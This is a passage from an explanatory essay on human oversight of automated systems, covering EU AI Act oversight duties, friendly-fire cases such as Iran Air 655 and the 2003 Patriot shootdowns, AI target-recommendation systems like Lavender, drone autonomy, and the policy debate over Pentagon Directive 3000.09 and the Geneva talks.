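- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

The last item assumes that a safe state exists. It does for software that reads scans, but not for an autopilot in flight.

The second is weaker than it looks, because training and instructions don't seem to prevent automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a hospital gives a radiologist ten seconds per scan. The Act separately requires organizations that use a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority, but that authority is of little use if they don't have time to exercise it. Gaube and colleagues warn that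 poor arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but whether anyone would press it in time depends on the operators. Planting errors to see whether operators catch them would be a better test than reading the training manual.

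These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and the sorting of emergency calls. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

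The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would keep medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, leaving the Commission to add rules through device law. Civil aviation already has a similar arrangement, in which regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

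A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A scan reader first sold to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14.

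## Weapons that engage targets under human supervision

Some weapons have also worked under human supervision for decades. Those most like Auto GCAS or a defibrillator shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, protects ships at close range, and a version called C-RAM protects bases on land. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles at much longer range, and Israel's Iron Dome mostly intercepts rockets aimed at towns. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

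### From a radar echo to a launch

A radar detects an object by the radio waves it reflects, and repeated readings give its speed and path. The software then classifies the object, mostly from its movement. Phalanx checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls between set limits, but these checks don't establish what the object is.

Larger systems also use *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

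If several threats arrive together, the software ranks them. A close-range gun usually fires at the most imminent one first. Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land, so it can avoid intercepting those heading for open ground.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system as an army psychologist to describe its two modes. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode is on the loop and can only veto a launch. A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Britain's Rapier system takes about six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, so anyone supervising a system that fast has to make the important decisions beforehand, such as when to turn on automatic fire.

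### Why militaries accept automatic fire

These weapons mostly destroy munitions, which have nobody aboard. They defend a limited area, and crews can restrict automatic fire to the minutes when an attack is likely. Waiting for approval could let a missile through, while a false alarm over an empty sea wastes only some ammunition. The argument for letting Auto GCAS act alone is similar. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar allowance by exempting supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target equipment rather than people.

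The case for these weapons is weaker where more people and objects other than the target are nearby. Phalanx can also fire at fast boats, but the land-based C-RAM engages only incoming projectiles, which Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Such mistakes can also happen at sea, however. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

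### Claims of success

Israeli officials usually say that Iron Dome stops about 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept. Outsiders can't check this without the radar data, and a government at war has good reasons to keep the data secret and to reassure its public.

Official estimates of Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War fell after the war. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. The US Army later lowered its estimate to about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992 GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true success rate may have been higher, because in most cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell.

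The evidence from the 2003 invasion of Iraq is better. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The board also described the Iraqi missiles as relatively slow. Its full report is classified.

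### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned air route and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator had left the IFF equipment set to listen near the airport after the airliner had moved on. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. When another officer called out that it might be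 a commercial flight, Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him. Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude as it changed. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

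Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation. Several crew members remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet. The ship's recordings show it at that height only as it fell, after the missiles had hit it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the decision to fire, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers had already declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The investigators also concluded that a captain who relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired.

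The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Investigators could correct the account because the ship had recorded its data.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

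The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

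The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with those rules but criticized the rules for not preventing the mistake.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. This was a sensible check, but it failed within two weeks. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the Patriot missile's seeker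 found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had revealed the classification problem, but that operators' training didn't cover it. Patriot's culture instead emphasized "trusting the system without question", which in effect taught crews automation bias.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft made roughly 41,000 flights, so the batteries shot down about one friendly flight in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. With only nine real missiles, the batteries could have hit no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000 to keep wrong engagements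 below 1% of the total.

### Opposite mistakes

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification. An instruction to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but too much trust contributed to the destruction of the Tornado. So neither case supports a simple rule about whether the human or the machine should make the final decision.

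The remedies also differed. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have let Rogers check the report himself. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and an Army briefing recommended manual operation (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). The Air Force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one.

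The accidents also shared some causes. Both crews expected an attack, had little time, and treated silence as a sign of hostility. An independent source of information would have helped both. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, had judged the same airliner not to be a threat. The Patriot crew could reach its headquarters, which had a wider picture of the airspace, only by radio relay through another battery.

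Both kinds of mistake occurred together in December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew had tagged the jets as "unknown" and that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew on duty also didn't know their IFF system was failing. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

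People also shoot down friendly aircraft without an automatic battery. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on December 4, 2026. All seven people aboard the four jets survived. It would be useful to compare fighter pilots with Patriot, but nobody has published how many correct engagements the pilots made.

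### Software that recommends targets

Air defences identify a threat from its path and speed. Membership of an armed group cannot be measured in this way, so software that recommends people as targets has to infer it from indirect evidence, such as their contacts or phone use. Analysts may have much longer than a Patriot crew to check a recommendation, but they may not use that time.

Some use of AI to find military targets is well documented. In November 2023 the Israeli military announced that it was using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly in Gaza. According to reports based on intelligence sources, the system mainly recommends buildings. In 2024 a senior technology official at US Central Command told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.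 Manson also reported a rare comparison between human analysts and the software, from an American army corps. The analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

The most serious allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rates how likely a person in Gaza is to be a militant. Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army approved it for general use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

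The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. But The Guardian (2024) found a recording of a talk from February 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described software that uses known members of an armed group to find unknown ones. The officer said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021 and people made the final decisions. So there is fairly good evidence that such software exists, but the claims about how people used Lavender rest mainly on the six officers' accounts. The Guardian also published those accounts, but Abraham had shared them, so that is not independent confirmation.

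If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or about five weeks of work for one person. The content of the check matters even more than its length, because confirming that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake but would catch almost none of the male police officers or aid workers marked because their contacts resemble a militant's.

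The Israeli statement does not settle how long analysts spent on each name, because requiring an independent examination does not rule out a very short one. Records of when analysts opened and approved each name would be much better evidence than either account, but the military has not published any.

Even a perfectly accurate list would not prevent civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it followed the law. Many of the dead could therefore be civilians whom nobody had mistaken for militants, so the number of civilian deaths can't measure the software's error rate.

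### Drones that lose their link

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually depend on a radio link, which jamming can cut just before the drone arrives. One common solution is to have the operator pick a target on the video image and let software follow it for the last part of the flight. The Pentagon would class this as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But if the link is cut, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view.

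Kateryna Bondar (2025) wrote in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that this kind of automation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Each hit would then take one or two drones instead of five to ten, which explains why both armies want the automation. The success rate measures only whether a drone hits its operator's intended target, not how often the software loses the target and follows something else, or what the failed drones strike.

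It is harder to establish that a drone has chosen a target by itself. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data connection. The panel did not show that any drone had attacked without one there, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. The evidence for Russia's V2U is better, because Ukraine's military intelligence has described the onboard computer found in recovered drones. A wreck can show what a drone was equipped to do, but usually not whether a person selected the target on its last flight.

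### The figures that are missing

A safety record for these weapons would need the same figures as one for a pump or an airliner, plus a count of the errors that supervisors caught.

| | Air defences | Software that recommends people | Drones that finish an attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Known for Patriot in 2003 | No official count of names reviewed or attacked | No count of attacks after a lost link |
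| Wrong engagements | Inquiries into some aircraft shot down by mistake | An alleged error rate of about 10% | None published |
| Errors caught by people | No systematic count | None published | None possible once the link is lost |
| Comparator | No rate for fighter pilots or manual operation | No rate for analysts working alone | Claimed hit rates with and without automation |

Patriot has the most complete record partly because its victims were allies. An air force knows when one of its aircraft is missing and can usually find out why. If software wrongly lists a man as a militant and he dies in a strike, the military that killed him may record a dead militant. To find such errors, investigators would need access to the military's files and would have to check a random sample of strikes against evidence that the software did not use.

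Even a careful official count can leave these people out. In December 2026 the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The definition Toropin quotes covers only attacks on American or allied forces by their own side. Drones pose a further problem because the operator's video stops when the link fails, and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded.

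## What differs when killing is the purpose

The safety record of an insulin pump or an autopilot depends partly on the conditions in which it is used. The people it affects want it to work, and its worst failures are usually hard to miss. The table compares six such conditions in civil systems and in two kinds of weapon: defences against missiles and rockets, and drones or software that pick out people.

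| Condition | Hospitals, aircraft, networks | Missile defence | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person shares the aim or has consented | Nearly always | Only the people it defends | No |
| Nobody tries to deceive the machine | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Errors come to light | Often | Usually, if an aircraft is lost | Often not |
| A safe default exists | Often | Holding fire, which may let a missile through | Holding fire, which an enemy can exploit |
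| Outsiders investigate | Routinely in aviation | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Someone answers for the result | Usually | Sometimes | Seldom |

### People who want the machine to fail

People with diabetes can refuse to wear an automated insulin pump, and those who wear one help it work by entering their meals. Nobody asks people under a flight path for their consent, but they too want the aircraft to land safely. A fighter on a target list wants the system to fail, and a civilian listed by mistake usually can't find out or object.

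Some philosophers argue that soldiers accept the risk of being killed when they take up arms. That may help to justify killing them, but it doesn't make them cooperate with the machine. Missile defence is closer to the civil cases, because the sailors on a ship want its guns to stop a missile and the missile has nobody aboard. Passengers on an airliner crossing the area, however, bear some of the risk without sharing the benefit.

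### Opponents who adapt

An enemy can study a weapon's software and then try to make it fail, whereas the A321's sensors near Bilbao froze by accident. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to show that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

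Such tests are hard to design because the enemy chooses the difficult cases. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. More tests on walking Marines would have lowered the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate without revealing these failures.

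The setting also matters. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but says they won't work in close combat on land. A child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that more data and computing power won't solve this problem. That prediction may be too strong, but close combat on land does involve more clutter, and an enemy can add to it deliberately.

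A missile has less room for deception because it has to fly at its target. Even so, Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up in flight in 1991, and the debris acted as accidental decoys. Civil systems also face some deception, such as the false satellite signals that now confuse airliners' navigation systems near some war zones.

### How a wrongful killing comes to light

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken the driver for a bomber. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". Reporters then visited the house, interviewed relatives and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage suggesting that the supposed explosives were water containers. The military admitted its mistake 19 days after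 the strike.

People made that decision, so it isn't evidence against automation in particular. But it does show how much may be needed to find an error, in this case witnesses, footage and reporters who could reach the house. Investigators rarely have all of these after a strike in a remote or besieged area.

The US Air Force's own inspector general conducted the formal review of the Kabul strike, whereas a safety board independent of the regulator investigates American air accidents. Weapons also lack an outside certifier. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each state checks its own and need not publish the result. The Pentagon's additional review of autonomous weapons is also internal.

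### Holding fire

A weapon sent to attack has a simpler safe default than an autopilot because it can refrain from attacking. The operator then usually loses an opportunity, but may get another.

But an enemy can trigger this default on purpose. If a drone breaks off whenever it loses contact with its operator, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the signal, so armies have a strong reason to build drones that carry on. An insulin pump can safely return to its preset dose when it loses the sensor signal partly because nobody gains by blocking that signal. A default also works only if the machine detects that something is wrong, so it doesn't help when the machine misidentifies a target with high confidence.

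If a ship under attack holds fire, its crew may die. Holding fire is therefore a less safe default for missile defence than for an attack drone, although missile defence meets most of the other conditions better.

### The accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the programmer may have warned about the weapon's limits, the commander could not have predicted what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

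The usual reply is that the commander who uses the weapon is responsible, as with artillery. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 takes this position and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), keeps commanders at every level "personally accountable". Ramos gives an example from August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the company commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

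Declaring a commander accountable is easier than blaming one fairly. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who relied on an approved weapon would often have had neither. The argument that commanders are accountable is strongest when they understand the weapon well enough to foresee how it might fail.

The gap also exists without autonomous weapons. The inspector general found no violation of law in the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the United States eventually agreed to compensate the families without accepting legal liability. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed lawsuits against the government and the makers of the ship's combat system because the deaths arose from combat.

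Civil systems rely less on finding someone guilty. The maker of an autonomous eye-screening device has accepted liability for its errors, and a regulator can have a faulty pump recalled even if nobody committed an offence. States could promise to compensate victims of autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Compensation would probably help families more than searching for a guilty programmer, but someone would still have to find the errors first.

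### A classifier that is 99% accurate

Suppose software scans 10,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are lawful targets. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, much higher than those of most detectors described so far.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other people | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Half of the 198 people flagged are not lawful targets. If the town had only ten lawful targets, about 91% of the flags would be wrong. For 95% of the flags to be right with 100 targets, specificity would have to rise to about 99.95%.

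The same software would do far better on a stretch of front line that most civilians had left. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people there were enemy soldiers, 99% of its flags would be right.

Breast screening has an even higher share of wrong flags. About 70% of the women whom radiologists recalled in the AI-supported group of the MASAI trial did not have cancer. That was acceptable because a recall leads to more tests, which usually rule out cancer in healthy women. After a missile strike has killed someone who was wrongly flagged, further checks cannot reverse the harm.

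Analysts can add a second test before a strike. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, it would keep 98 of the 99 real targets on the list and one of the 99 people flagged by mistake. But if analysts looked at the same data as the software and rejected only a tenth of the mistaken names, about 89 would remain. A person's approval is therefore most valuable when it draws on evidence the software did not use.

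The earlier rule for acting without approval leads to a similar conclusion. When a flag has a 50% chance of being right, attacking is better only if killing the wrong person does less harm than letting a target go. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, as there is when a flag is wrong half the time.

The example favours the software in one respect, because it treats being a lawful target as a fixed property. A person's status can change between the flag and the strike, unlike a tumour's between the scan and the biopsy. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only while doing so.

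### Arkin's case for better conduct

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until a suspected enemy shoots first. It doesn't panic or take revenge. It could also combine information from many sensors and report unlawful acts by the soldiers around it.

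Arkin used soldiers' actual behavior as his standard of comparison. In a 2006 US Army survey, about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

Arkin proposed a robot with an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against rules from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It would block any attack that a rule forbids or that no rule calls for. He expected such robots to work first in narrow missions with few civilians nearby, and supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard.

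The governor's main weakness is that it applies its rules to what the robot perceives. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor can still permit the attack, even if its rules are perfect. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, objected that sensors and software could not distinguish civilians from fighters well enough. Great improvements in machine vision since then weaken that objection, but nobody has published a comparison of how well machines and soldiers make this distinction when enemies try to deceive them. A robot also follows whatever rules its owner installs. An army that wants to commit atrocities could remove the governor, whereas some soldiers refuse unlawful orders.

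Arkin is right to compare machines with real soldiers, but much of the benefit doesn't require a machine that can attack by itself. The same software could block a soldier's shot or warn that the evidence conflicts, while a person still had to authorize every attack. Ramos believes such a system might have changed the outcome in 2009. A fault in the software could not start an attack. A wrongly blocked shot could endanger the soldier, though, so an override would be necessary.

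### Heyns and dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Heyns argued that even if machines killed fewer civilians, it might be wrong to let them decide who dies, because they can't weigh the value of a life or show mercy as a person can. Killing people this way, he argued, would treat them as objects. He called on states to suspend work on such weapons while they agreed on rules.

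Critics reply that death by artillery shell is no more dignified than death by autonomous weapon, and that most people would rather survive because a machine held fire than die after a human had thought about it. The comparison with artillery isn't exact, because somebody chose where to aim the shell. An anti-personnel mine is a closer match, since nobody chooses its victim. Most countries have banned those mines, though mainly because they maim civilians long after a war.

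A safety record can't settle this dispute, because anyone who accepts Heyns's argument would have to oppose the machines even if they halved civilian deaths. That position is very hard to accept. The argument is strongest while nobody knows whether the machines would save lives, and it hardly applies to missile defence, which attacks objects rather than people.

### Speed

The military argument for autonomy is partly that human operators won't be able to handle the amount of data or the pace of decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank paper, makes this argument and estimates that one small drone attack in Ukraine takes three to six people and that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025 Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, about 170 a day. The paper also argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral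 posture" while Russia learns from experience.

The argument is strong for defence, because the attacker sets the deadline, but weaker for attack, where commanders can often wait. A building will probably still be there in an hour, though a missile launcher may not be. The paper also notes that rescuing the two-person crew of an F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft. That is a good reason to take people out of cockpits, but not to let aircraft choose their own targets, since they can be controlled remotely.

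The evidence that America's rivals are ahead is mixed as well. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the opposite worry from a hearing in Washington. If software produces targets faster than people can check them, either the checks become shallow or the people slow the process and commanders want to remove them. Hiring more analysts to check more names would preserve the second test but sacrifice some speed.

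Two fast systems could also react to each other before anyone intervened. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones down by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. Two hostile armies have no exchange that can pause both sides, which is why Scharre has warned of a "flash war".

### Meaningful human control

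Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave it more content in a 2016 briefing paper. They began with two claims. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them doesn't have meaningful control. They then listed four main requirements:

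- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the technology and the place of use
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability for what happens

These requirements don't match the distinction between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. An analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds is in the loop but would probably fail the second and third requirements. A ship's crew that turns on automatic fire over an empty sea for ten minutes is on the loop and might meet all four.

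The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed more specific rules. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those that target people. It would let the rest target only objects that are military by nature, limit where and for how long they operate, and keep them away from civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November 18, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

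The American standard is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a commander can exercise judgement when launching a weapon and then have no control over it. The word "appropriate" also lets the level vary, and the United States told a meeting in Geneva in 2018 that no fixed level suits every situation. Michael Horowitz, the responsible Pentagon official at the time, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

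Suppose a commander wants to release 50 drones that have no radio link, to attack anything that looks like artillery within a 20-kilometre square for six hours. The directive could allow this after testing and senior review. The ICRC's rules probably would not, because the area is large, civilians may live there and nobody could intervene. If the drones targeted soldiers instead of artillery, the ICRC's ban would apply regardless of the size of the area.

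One reasonable defence of the American standard is that more manual control isn't always safer, since a guided munition that corrects its own path can carry out a commander's intention better than one a person steers. But the directive never defines a minimum level of judgement, so an outsider can hardly show that a given level was inappropriate. Roff and Moyes's requirements are also vague, but they at least lead to questions with factual answers, such as how much time the operator had and what the operator knew about the area.

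### Where Directive 3000.09 stands

The January 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three, including two of the same officials, to approve them again before use. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon moved from the front line to the town, as in the example above, would need a new review under this rule if somebody recognized the change as substantial.

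The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, with yearly reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

People disagree about what the update should change. Just Security favours tighter definitions without an overhaul. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drones themselves. This is a sensible extension, because the important decision can happen in that software, which a directive covering only munitions would miss. But the proposed definition still applies only to software that acts without further intervention by an operator, so it wouldn't clearly cover a system whose recommendations people approve in seconds. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the update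 shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

The directive's wording matters more because other limits have weakened. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places the directive at the centre of Washington's debate over military AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers can't set such limits, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite.

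### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. They have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

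The treaty's review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide later whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, adds that the experts must work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block the draft.

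Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty and wanted states to negotiate it within a year. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* also counts states that were only open to negotiating one.

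The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Existing law does prohibit attacking civilians with any weapon, but it is mostly enforced after an attack and depends on somebody discovering and investigating the error. A ban on certain weapons, or limits on where they may operate, would apply before anyone died.

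Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as happened with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Neither ban needed the consent of every military power. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty, so a similar one might not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

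*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that calls for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The plan may need new legislation, but if it stays on schedule, the command will be operating before the experts' mandate ends.

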